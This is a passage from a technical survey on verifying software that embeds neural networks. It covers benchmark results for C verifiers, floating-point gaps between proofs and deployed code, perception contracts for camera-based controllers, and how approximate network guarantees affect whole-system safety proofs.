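The average time per starting cell rose from 28 minutes without lookahead to 72 minutes with one extra call and 107 minutes with three. Analysing the network accounts for almost none of the increase. The paper gives its share of the time as 45, 15 and 11 percent, or 11 to 12 minutes in all three cases. The time spent on the C code rose from about 15 minutes to 62 and then 95. For this program, a faster network analyser would not have much reduced the time needed to verify the guarded version.

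### Work since 2021

Most of the later work on networks in a loop concerns mathematical models rather than C programs. Verisig 2.0 (2021) and POLAR (2022), which Manino and colleagues cite as examples of progress, analyse a network that controls a physical system described by equations. Both tools also carry sets through the network and back into the system, and can handle continuous motion, which Crab cannot. But these models have no arrays or pointers, and little of the branching that took up most of the time in the lookahead experiments.

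Other researchers went back to splitting the problem, as Zhou and Tripakis did in 2023. An exact solver timed out on their unsplit formula, which suggests that exact joint analysis becomes too slow very early as problems grow. The result isn't direct evidence against the Racetrack method, because abstract interpretation accepts a coarser answer.

### Compiling the network to C

Translating the network into C removes the need for two analysers. Existing converters turn a trained network file into plain C, with the weights as arrays and the layers as loops. A software verifier can then check the network like any other function, without converting between two abstract domains. The verifier also models the rounded arithmetic that the computer performs.

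The 912 tasks from Manino and colleagues make up the benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Each is a C program that chooses arbitrary inputs within stated limits, runs neural network code and checks a condition on the result. The researchers knew the correct verdict for most tasks in advance. They had tried every possible 32-bit input to the smallest functions, and had built many of the networks so that the verdict followed from their design. Each of the eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

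The averages, 11 percent correct and 3 percent wrong, hide large differences between the verifiers.

| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Wrong: reported a false error | Wrong: missed a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

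PeSCo's ten mistakes are the most dangerous because it declared faulty code safe, whereas false errors only waste time. Many of CBMC's false errors came from mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which some networks apply at every node. CBMC lets most calls to these library functions return any number, sometimes limited to a plausible range. When the researchers supplied C code for the functions, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25, while its correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354.

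Size was a harder problem. The average verifier solved 42 percent of the tasks about a single layer but less than 10 percent of those in each category of complete networks. The benchmark's 296 reinforcement-learning tasks use networks with two layers of 64 to 256 nodes, about the size of the Racetrack network. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven verifiers solved none.

These tasks also involve only a single run of the network, with no program around it. Racetrack calls its network up to 50 times, and each output affects the next input, so a verifier that can't analyse a single run is unlikely to be able to verify the whole program.

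### More recent results

Software verifiers improve when people test them on neural networks. SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, added the current version of the benchmark to its tasks for the 2026 edition. That edition had 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 C tasks (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). The organisers group the neural network tasks with other floating-point programs and don't score them separately (SV-COMP, *Benchmark Verification Tasks*). A version of ESBMC had the best score in that category, with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points, while CBMC scored −785 because wrong verdicts lose many points (SV-COMP, *15th Competition on Software Verification*, 2026).

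Manino and colleagues also tracked one verifier, ESBMC, through nine years of competitions. On their benchmark, the 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Some other verifiers improved in 2026, though less than they had after the first version of the benchmark appeared.

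The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC show that these tools can't always be trusted. They produced about 350 correct proofs of safety each, which looked like a large improvement, but they also declared more than 200 faulty programs safe. A bug in an unrelated part of the verifier caused the errors, and its developers found it only after the first version of the benchmark came out.

### Why exact arithmetic isn't enough

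Checking C code is attractive because a proof about real numbers may not apply to the program that runs. The earlier example, x / (|x| + 1), is SoftSign, a function that some networks apply at each node.

Manino and colleagues give two inputs, 15 and about 15.00000286, for which the result decreases in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For 15, the function returns 15/16, or 0.9375.

Computers store only some numbers exactly. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are u = 2⁻²⁰ apart, which is about one millionth, and between 16 and 32 they are 2u apart. The second input is exactly 15 + 3u. Adding 1 should give 16 + 3u, but this number doesn't exist in the 32-bit format. It lies halfway between 16 + 2u and 16 + 4u, and the usual rounding rule picks 16 + 4u. The program therefore computes

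(15 + 3u) / (16 + 4u)

The denominator has grown proportionally more than the numerator, so the quotient is slightly below 15/16 and rounds to 0.93749994. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, even though the deployed function decreases here.

An error of 0.00000006 rarely matters by itself, but a network performs thousands of rounded operations. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed how to exploit such errors systematically. They took a network that a verifier had guaranteed would give the same answer after small changes to an input, and searched efficiently for inputs that broke the guarantee in practice. They also constructed networks that caused another verifier to produce wrong results.

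*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains why more careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve the problem. Many verifiers, including the method behind Eran, already allow for their own rounding errors. This makes their bounds correct for the ideal network, but the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order or at a different precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in either format if the order is changed to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

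An attacker can use such a sum to make a network's behaviour depend on how it is computed. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave under particular orders or precisions of computation, and every verifier they tested missed the bad behaviour. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, so the same input may give different outputs. The loop proof for the car would still hold, since it needs only that every answer satisfies the contract, but the network proof would have to cover every possible order.

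Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the implementation gap. It is less clear how often the gap matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Manino and colleagues translated existing network tasks into C and reran the known counterexamples on the new code. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still worked. That is reassuring, but they had no comparable way to recheck the properties that verifiers had proved true, which are the ones a safety proof relies on.

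If rounding can be proved to change the network's answer by at most δ, the gap is easy to close in the car's proof. The verifier has to show that the ideal network stays within 1.25 − δ instead of 1.25. But finding a reliable δ requires knowing how the deployed code does its arithmetic. The standard file format for networks doesn't specify the order of operations. C code is more definite, but the widely used C99 standard leaves the accuracy of arithmetic and mathematical functions to each implementation. Szász and colleagues point out that fixed-point arithmetic may be a better basis for such a proof, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

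### Joint analysis or a split proof?

A joint analysis is more precise than a contract about which inputs matter. If the network gives a bad output for a combination of position and speed that the program never produces, a joint analysis can still succeed, but verification against a contract that covers that combination fails. A contract for Racetrack would also be hard to write, because whether a move is safe depends on the map, the velocity and all the moves that follow.

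The split proof is more precise about how the network's outputs relate to its inputs, at least when a person knows which relation to use. The car's contract is a single line, and together with one loop invariant it proves that the car stays safe forever. A joint analysis that keeps a separate range for each variable fails on the car's second pass through the loop. The joint analysis doesn't need a hand-written contract or invariant, but someone may still have to choose a suitable domain, as Christakis and colleagues did with Boxes.

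The split proof saves machine time because one network proof covers every call. The joint analysis has to analyse the network again for each new set of inputs, and in Racetrack it also has to restart for every starting cell. Checking the network as C code takes so much more machine time that it is not yet practical for a whole program, but it may still be useful for checking an activation function or a small layer exactly as it will run.

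Retraining favours the split proof even more, since only the network proof has to be rerun. A joint analysis has to be rerun in full, because new weights may change the network's output at the first call and therefore every later input. For one of the Racetrack maps, each rerun takes up to four hours on 48 cores, and a starting cell that was provably safe with the old network may not be provably safe with the new one.

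## Where does the contract come from?

The split proof starts from a contract. For the crosswind car, the contract can be derived with a few lines of algebra because the network's inputs and output are quantities that already appear in the code proof. Many networks take camera images instead, and nobody can write a formula for the images that show a pedestrian.

### Contracts that people can write

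Contracts are easy to write for numeric controllers. The vancomycin contract follows from how the drug builds up and decays, and engineers write the rules for collision-avoidance networks by hand. *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (Tan, Zhu and Guo, 2021) argues that contracts suit networks inside databases, operating systems and computer networks just as well, because these networks must be fast, and therefore small, and their inputs and outputs have a clear meaning.

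One example is a learned index. A database keeps its records sorted by key, and the index predicts where in the sorted list a key belongs. The contract requires every prediction to be within ε slots of the right position. If the keys begin 2, 8, 14, key 8 is at position 1, counting from 0. For any key between 2 and 14, the prediction must lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The contract also covers keys that aren't in the database, because a search for all records from 5 to 12 starts and ends at such keys. The test database has 190,000 keys and the contract has about as many lines, but a program can generate those lines from the data.

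Whenever the verifier found a key that broke the contract, the researchers added it to the training data with its correct position and retrained. They started with ε = 100 and raised it by 50 if a model still failed after five retrainings. Six of the ten models that make the final prediction passed immediately. Three needed ε = 150, and the last needed 13 retrainings and ε = 200.

Raising ε changes the contract, so the code around the index has to search up to 200 slots from the prediction instead of 100, which takes a little longer. The crosswind car's proof does not allow its contract to be loosened in this way.

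Tan, Liu and colleagues developed this loop of training and verification further in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023), and Lin, He and colleagues collected verification problems from the same area in *NN4SysBench* (2024). Other tasks have no obvious contract even though their inputs are simple. Tan, Zhu and Guo mention recommending films to a new user, where nobody can say what the right answer is.

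### When the input is an image

A contract for a pedestrian detector should cover every image that shows a pedestrian. A neural network verifier needs that condition as a formula over pixel values, but anyone who had such a formula could use it instead of the network. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that if the contract allows every possible array of pixels, verification always produces counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without any texture.

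One way around this is to treat the camera and the network as a single component that takes the true state of the world as input and outputs an estimate of it. The contract then doesn't have to mention images. The crosswind program already describes its sensor this way, as the position plus any number from −0.25 to 0.25. The same line could serve as the contract for a camera and a network that estimate the car's position.

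A perception contract generalises that line. It is a map M from each true state x to the set M(x) of answers that the network may give in that state. Write o(x, e) for the answer that the camera and network actually give in state x under conditions e, such as the light or the weather. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of M:

- Conformance: for every state x and all conditions e in the stated ranges, o(x, e) is in M(x).
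- Correctness: if the call may return any value in M(x), the program still has the system property.

To prove the program correct, we verify its code while treating the network call as a restricted havoc, meaning that the call can return any value the contract allows. The range of states must include every state the system can reach, but a crude over-approximation is enough.

The two requirements conflict. The code proof is easiest when M(x) contains only the true value, but no real network conforms to that contract. Any network conforms if M(x) contains every possible answer, but then the contract doesn't help prove the code correct.

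### Fitting the set to the data and the program

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) builds such sets for an electric car that uses a camera to keep its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane-marking pixels. Other code uses these pixels to compute the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The controller then steers by ψ + arctan(K·d / v), up to a limit, where v is the speed and K is a constant.

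Their construction has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into cells. One cell, for example, covers distances from 0.9 to 1.2 metres and headings from 12 to 15 degrees.
2. Run the network on at least 300 simulated images per cell and fit a linear function from the true values to the network's answers. This function gives the centre of the set. It may differ from the truth, because a network can have a consistent bias in some part of the lane.
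3. Find the answer closest to the centre that would break the invariant from some state in the cell. The radius of the set is just below the distance to that answer. If no answer would break the invariant, the radius is infinite.
4. Replace the network in the C code with an arbitrary value from the set, and check the program with the software verifier CBMC.

The crosswind car gives a simple example of step 3. Suppose its controller is the hand-written formula previous − 2 · reading. Suppose also that a camera replaces the sensor, and its estimates are off by at most r. By the calculation in the code proof, these errors can put the next position off by up to 3r, and the wind can move the car by up to 1 more. The car stays on the road as long as 3r + 1 is at most 3, so the radius is 2/3 of a metre. This number depends on the road, the wind and the controller, and finding it requires no images.

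The data therefore determine where the set lies, and the program limits its size. Correctness holds by construction for the formulas. CBMC confirms it for the C code, which uses the library function `atan2` where the formula has the arctangent of a fraction, and every contract in the study passed this check. However, the construction does not guarantee that the network's answers fall inside the set.

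### How often real answers fell inside the set

To find out, Hsieh and colleagues ran LaneNet on further simulated images and counted how many of its answers fell inside the set. When they divided the map into 160 cells, the finest division they used, over 90 percent of the answers fell inside the set in several cells, but almost none did in a band of cells through the middle of the map.

The low scores come from the invariant, which requires the car's tracking error never to increase. When the tracking error is zero, any mistake in the estimate increases it, so the radius shrinks to zero. This happens when the car is centred and pointing straight ahead, which poses little danger, and also when it is off centre but its heading exactly compensates. With two other measures of tracking error, the low scores moved to where this explanation predicts. Even so, the contract provides almost no information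 about the real network in those cells, and someone would have to find a better invariant.

The shape of the sets also lowers the scores, because some answers outside them are harmless. Each set is a disc around its centre, but the controller uses only the sum ψ + arctan(K·d / v), so errors in distance and angle can cancel out.

Smaller cells gave higher scores, and so did testing on two-lane roads alone rather than a mix of two, four and six lanes. The pattern was similar for a farm robot that steers between rows of corn or tobacco and hits the plants if it strays more than 0.228 metres from the middle.

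### Narrowing the conditions

Li and colleagues work in the opposite order. They first choose what share of the network's answers the set must contain, then fit the set to that share. If the system isn't safe with that set, they narrow the conditions under which the contract has to hold.

The main example is an aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 kilometres out. A network finds key points on the runway, and standard geometry turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The system property is that the aircraft stays inside a series of shrinking boxes that lead to the touchdown point. The conditions are the ambient light's brightness and the sun's angle.

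The algorithm, called DaRePC, samples states and conditions, then fits the centre and radius of the set as functions of the state. It then computes an over-approximation of where the aircraft can go if every answer comes from the set. If that region stays inside the boxes, the algorithm returns the contract. If the region lies completely outside its box at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If it is only partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, discards the conditions under which the estimates are worst, and fits a new contract.

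The researchers also applied it to a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates under varying light and fog.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the contract had to contain | 90% | 70% |
| Share it contained in the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of narrowing | 12 | 23 |
| Safe test flights under the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Share of answers inside the contract on those flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
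| Unsafe test flights under the discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For the landing system, the algorithm discarded most conditions with very dim or very bright light. It also discarded some with nearly normal brightness, because glare from the sun hid the key points on the runway. Some dim conditions remained because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. For another range of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from that range failed.

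The safety computation assumes that every answer satisfies the contract, but 7.6 percent of the sampled answers in the landing study and 27.6 percent in the drone study did not. In one of the 30 landings, the aircraft left the region the algorithm had computed but stayed inside the required boxes.

The measured shares are also less certain than they look. Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that, with about 34,000 samples, the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one. But the inequality requires the contract to be chosen before the samples are drawn, and the published algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. The test flights are better evidence, but there were few of them.

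### Working backwards from the system property

A contract can also come from the system property alone, without images or a network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives one this way for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The aircraft's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates its heading and its distance from the centre line. The system property requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

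The simplest version models the aircraft and its controller with three ranges for the distance (left, centre and right) and three for the heading (left, straight and right). The network may return any of the nine combinations. The algorithm marks the states that violate the system property, then works backwards and marks every state from which no network output could prevent a violation. The contract forbids any output that leads to a marked state.

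The result is the weakest possible assumption, meaning a network satisfies it exactly when the modelled system is safe with that network. The crosswind contract is stronger, since a network can break it and still keep the car on the road.

Suppose the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing right. In the model, only a left turn keeps it safe, and the controller turns left for three of the nine estimates:

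- right of centre, pointing right
- right of centre, pointing straight
- at the centre, pointing right

The contract allows all three. The network may be wrong about the position by several metres, as long as the controller still turns left.

These contracts can be much smaller than the systems they come from. A version that the aircraft can check from the estimates alone has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model. With 101 distance ranges instead of three, this version has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop. However, the method needs a finite model, and the guarantee depends on how well that model's rough approximation of the aircraft's motion matches how it actually moves.

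### Proved for the code, tested on the network

None of these studies proved that the network meets its contract. Marabou proved this for the crosswind car, but the evidence for a perception contract comes only from a sample of images, and a single output outside the set the contract allows breaks the contract.

Păsăreanu and colleagues object that the approach of Hsieh's group gives only a probabilistic measure of how close the network is to its contract. But they consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets their own contract. Such a proof is difficult partly because nobody has a complete mathematical description of how light, weather and road surface affect a camera image. Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect full formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future, as they write in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate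 Abstractions*, the 2022 journal version of the lane-keeping study.

A contract gives testers an exact target, because every image whose true state is known either passes or fails. Testers usually measure how far the network's estimates are from the truth, but this is a poor measure of safety because the same error can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another.

A network can meet its contract much more often than it gives the right answer, as TaxiNet shows. Păsăreanu and colleagues published a model of TaxiNet's errors based on 11,108 images. When the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the network gets the distance range right 60.2 percent of the time and the heading range right 51.6 percent of the time. If the two errors are independent, as the model assumes, it gets both right only 31 percent of the time, but it gives one of the three estimates the contract allows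 74 percent of the time. In the coarse model, each of the other 26 percent of estimates sends the aircraft off the taxiway or turns it too far.

This is a good reason to write a perception contract, but the proof about the network is still missing. The result of such a test also depends on which images the testers chose. Hsieh and colleagues sampled states and conditions uniformly, and they warn against reading the share of answers inside the set as the probability that the car is safe. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) went further and tested their contracts on images collected while the systems were running. They report that contracts learned from a finite set of images generalised well to these.

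### Stating the assumption inside the network

Cheng and colleagues proved a property of an image network itself. Audi had developed the network to choose the next point and direction for a car to follow. One requirement was that it should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

"The road bends to the right" is a condition on images, so it has no formula. The researchers trained a small detector for it. The detector reads the values in one of the last layers of Audi's network instead of the image, and the network computes its own answer from the same values. A verifier can therefore ignore the image and the many earlier layers, and search for values in that layer that make the detector report a right bend and the network steer far left. If there are none, the requirement holds for every image on which the detector is correct.

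This search needs limits on the layer's values. Limits that cover every possible array of pixels can be too loose to prove anything. The researchers used the smallest and largest values that occurred on the training images, and sometimes also limited the differences between neighbouring nodes. The proof applies only when the values for later images stay within these limits, so the car has to check this as it drives.

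They proved the requirement about steering far left with data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect the network itself is at fault.

For other conditions, the method failed at an earlier stage. A detector for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the network's last layers discarding information that doesn't affect its output. If so, the method works only for conditions that do affect the output.

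Testing is still needed because the detector can be wrong. If it misses a right bend, the proof doesn't cover that image. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the detector misses it. Cheng and colleagues claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network behaves safely on all the training images that the detector missed. Retraining the network changes the values in the layer, so the detector, the limits and the proof have to be redone, but the contract for the taxiing aircraft would stay the same.

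### Reading a contract in reverse

A running program has the network's estimate but not the true state, so it can't look up M(x). But it can use the contract in reverse to find the true states that could have produced the estimate. For example, if a sensor is off by at most 0.25, a reading of 1 means the position is between 0.75 and 1.25.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to produce such sets for a quadcopter that finds its landing pad by camera. On test data, the pad's true position was outside the set less than 0.2 percent of the time. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used these sets, while a controller without them failed.

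*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to cruise control. Its controller acts on the most dangerous state in the set instead of the network's single estimate. The researchers tested it in 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 and made the trips 2.8 percent longer on average. The researchers think it failed in the other 12 because the sets, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the true state.

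### Contracts since 2025

Several recent papers change what a perception contract can express. For example, in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target and must keep decreasing. Such a contract can show that an aircraft converges to its landing path, whereas an invariant shows only that it stays within limits.

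*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to derive a bound on the network's error from errors measured on held-out data. The bound varies with the state because a network's errors are often larger in some states than in others. A single bound would have to cover the worst state, making it looser than necessary in the others.

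Other work deals with how contracts fit together. *ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for verifying a system component by component, using proofs for some components and tests for others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, argues that contracts are not enough if information changes meaning between components. For example, one component may correctly report the distance to a pedestrian, but the guarantee is useless if a conversion step attaches that distance to a parked car. This is another form of the embedding gap, involving objects and their relations rather than scaled numbers.

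In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace the set of allowed answers with a range of probabilities for each possible estimate. A rare large error no longer breaks the contract, but the code proof yields a probability that the system is safe instead of a guarantee. They also point out that nobody had studied what earlier perception contracts guarantee once the images look different from those used to build them.

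## What does it mean for a contract to hold only approximately?

Marabou proved that the crosswind car's network meets its contract exactly. For most networks the evidence falls short of that, in one of four ways:

- **Slack.** The network stays within a looser limit than the contract sets, such as 1.35 instead of 1.25, for every allowed input.
- **Partial coverage.** The network satisfies the guarantee on part of the allowed input region, and on the rest it either fails or nobody knows.
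- **Failure probability.** If the inputs follow a stated distribution, the network violates the guarantee with probability at most p.
- **Confidence.** The number p comes from a test procedure that yields a correct bound with a probability of, say, 99.9 percent.

The code proof assumes an exact contract. If the contract has slack or partial coverage, we can often repair the proof and still get a theorem about every run. If it has a failure probability, we need a different kind of conclusion.

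### A guarantee with slack

Suppose engineers retrain the car's network, and for readings between −3.25 and 3.25 Marabou can now prove only

|change + 2 · reading − previous| < 1.35

The limit is 0.1 looser than before, so one might expect the car to stay within 3.1 metres of the centre line instead of 3, with the rest of the proof unchanged.

The code proof bounds the car's distance from the centre line by adding the network's deviation, the sensor errors (at most 0.75) and the effect of the wind (at most 1). The total used to be 3 metres and is now 3.1. But a car 3.1 metres from the centre line can produce a reading of 3.35, and the contract assumes readings of at most 3.25. Marabou never checked readings above that limit, so the network might return anything for them. The proof then can't bound the car's next position, so the induction fails rather than giving a bound that is 0.1 metres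 looser.

The danger is real for some controllers. Take one that always returns previous − 2 · reading + 1.34, which satisfies the looser guarantee everywhere:

| Pass | Wind shift | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Change | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| 3 | +1 | 3.09 | | | | |

The car is off the road on the third pass. The retrained network may never behave like this, since it might exceed 1.25 only at a few harmless inputs. The code proof can't take that into account, because the contract is its only assumption about the network.

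To see what would repair the proof, write g for the guarantee's limit, a for the largest reading the assumption allows, s for the largest sensor error and w for the largest wind shift. The induction needs two inequalities:

g + 3s + w ≤ 3 (the car stays on the road)

g + 4s + w ≤ a (the next reading satisfies the assumption)

With the original numbers, the left-hand sides are exactly 3 and 3.25, so neither inequality has any slack. A sensor with an error of at most 0.2 would create some. The first sum is then 0.6 + 1 + 1.35 = 2.95, and readings stay within 3.15. Both inequalities hold, so the proof works with the new numbers. Limiting the wind shift to 0.9 would also be just enough.

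If the road were 6.2 metres wide, a bound of 3.1 would be good enough, but Marabou would have to prove the looser guarantee for readings up to 3.35. If it did, the result would degrade by only 0.1. It is therefore useful to verify a network on a somewhat larger input region than the contract requires, so that a small miss in the guarantee doesn't lead to inputs that nobody has checked.

Slack doesn't build up in this program, because the network's new answer cancels the predicted position on every pass. If a program instead added the network's answers to a running total, an error of 0.1 per call could reach 1 after ten calls and keep growing.

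A contract with no margin also causes problems for the verifier. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier editions of their competition accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it. In principle, both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer refutes another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise, because rounding can still decide cases very close to the limit.

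### A guarantee on part of the input region

A verifier that splits a hard problem into smaller input regions, called boxes, may run out of time before deciding all of them. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), but it can still run out of time.

How often this happens depends on the network. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. Image classifiers are harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 queries about whether small changes to an image could change a classifier's answer, using six classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With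 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 queries undecided, or 5 percent. For one classifier, the share was 14.3 percent. Over the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave correct answers to 3,164 of 3,373 problems.

More time doesn't help if the network really fails on part of the region. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks. On one task, the five best networks had no collisions in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs on which it would steer into a wall. None of the hundreds of networks they analysed was safe on its whole input region.

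The reason part of the region is missing doesn't affect the code proof. The network's contract now has a narrower assumption, which the program must meet. Someone has to prove that the program never passes the network an input from the unproved region, or add code that prevents it.

The crosswind car can illustrate both. Suppose Marabou proves the original guarantee, with its limit of 1.25, everywhere except in the corner where both readings are at least 3. The program never reaches that corner. If one reading is at least 3 while the car is on the road, the sensor must have erred in the positive direction. In the formula from the code proof,

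(change + 2 · reading − previous) − 2d₁ + d₀

d₁ is the error in the current reading. If it is positive, the total is below 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. The next position is then below 2.5, and the next reading is below 2.75. Two readings in a row can't both be 3 or more. Adding this fact to the loop invariant completes the proof, and nobody has to run the verifier again.

The opposite corner, where the previous reading is at most −3 and the current one is at least 3, is different. The contract allows a jump of almost 6 metres in one step, so some sequences of wind shifts and sensor errors do lead there. Here the program needs a guard:

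```
if previous <= -3 and reading >= 3:
    change = previous - 2 * reading
else:
    change = network(reading, previous)
```

The formula in the first branch satisfies the guarantee for any readings. The guarded call therefore meets the original contract, and the code proof applies unchanged. The guard has to cover the entire unproved region, which takes some care if the verifier reports its boxes in the network's scaled units.

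Few programs have a one-line formula to use as a fallback. A common substitute is a shield, a separate component that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues measured an overhead of 31 to 40 times when a shield checked every step, although it changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions. They therefore used it only where it might be needed. A sampling tool proposed boxes that looked safe, and Marabou then tried to prove each one safe. The shield stayed on wherever Marabou found a counterexample.

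*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends this to robots that follow instructions in everyday language using large models that no verifier can handle. A small network with two layers of 32 nodes chooses the final action from simple sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, and a short vector from the large model. The analysis lets that vector take any value in its range, so the result doesn't depend on how the large model interprets the scene.

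In simulation, the analysis certified between 78.9 and 99.4 percent of the small network's input region, and a shield covered the rest. The shielded robots had no safety violations, and the shield replaced at most 1.13 percent of their actions. The shield's effect on success rates varied. In one version of indoor navigation, it lowered the share of successful runs from 80.1 to 68.2 percent.

However, "certified" is weaker here than in the 2024 work. The certificate comes from sampling, and it establishes with 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified region is unsafe. The shield is off in that region, so nothing blocks an unsafe action there. The 0.5 percent is a share of the region's volume, not of the robot's time. To bound the share of unsafe steps, the paper multiplies it by the highest density with which the robot visits any part of the region. If the robot spends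 ten times as long in some spots as an even spread would imply, the bound for the 78.9 percent case rises to about 3.9 percent of steps.

One can also test the unproved region, as *ScenicProver* does for an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. Two sensors have a manufacturer's guarantee that holds only in certain conditions, such as when there is no rain or snow. Both guarantees apply in 35 percent of the simulated scenes. For those scenes, a proof shows that the median of the three readings is accurate, however badly the third sensor performs, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65 percent. After 8 hours, this method gave a lower bound of 94.59 percent, with 99.8 percent confidence, on the probability that the car keeps its distance. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55 percent. The proof raised the bound, but the result is still a probability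 because the other 65 percent of scenes were only tested.

### A guarantee that fails with some probability

Suppose the car's network violates its guarantee on 0.1 percent of inputs, and nobody knows which ones. The code proof in *Vehicle* begins "for every function h, if h satisfies the contract", and h satisfies the contract only if it meets the guarantee on every allowed input. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that fails on even one pair of readings. A network that is right 99.9 percent of the time doesn't guarantee that the car is safe 99.9 percent of the time.

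But the steps of the proof establish more than the theorem states. The induction never uses the guarantee for all inputs at once. On each pass, it uses the guarantee only for the two readings that the program has just passed to the network. The same steps therefore prove a statement about individual runs:

Whatever function h the program calls, the car stays on the road in every run where all of h's answers satisfy the guarantee.

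This applies to flawed networks too. If the car leaves the road, the network must have given at least one bad answer earlier in the run, so

Pr(the car leaves the road) ≤ Pr(at least one answer in the run violates the guarantee)

With this inequality, a probabilistic guarantee about the network implies one about the system, whereas the original theorem applied only when the network's guarantee was certain. *ScenicProver* builds the same idea into its definition of a contract, which a single run either satisfies or violates. If every run that satisfies one contract provably satisfies a second, any lower bound on the probability of satisfying the first is also a lower bound for the second.

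The right-hand side concerns a whole run, while a tester usually measures single calls. Getting from one to the other takes further rules.

A failure probability also requires a distribution, which the crosswind program doesn't have. The program allows each wind shift to be any number from −1 to 1 but assigns no probabilities to these values. To get a failure probability, someone has to replace each such choice with a distribution, and the result depends on the distributions they pick.

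Two networks can have the same failure probability even though only one is safe, as the two corners from the previous example show. Each corner is a square with sides of 0.25 in an input region of 6.5 by 6.5. If a tester draws pairs of readings uniformly from that region, a network that fails everywhere in one corner and nowhere else has a failure probability of about 0.15 percent, whichever corner it is. The car is safe if the bad corner is the one where both readings are at least 3, because it never gets there, but if the bad corner is the opposite one, a sufficiently unlucky sequence of gusts takes the car into it.

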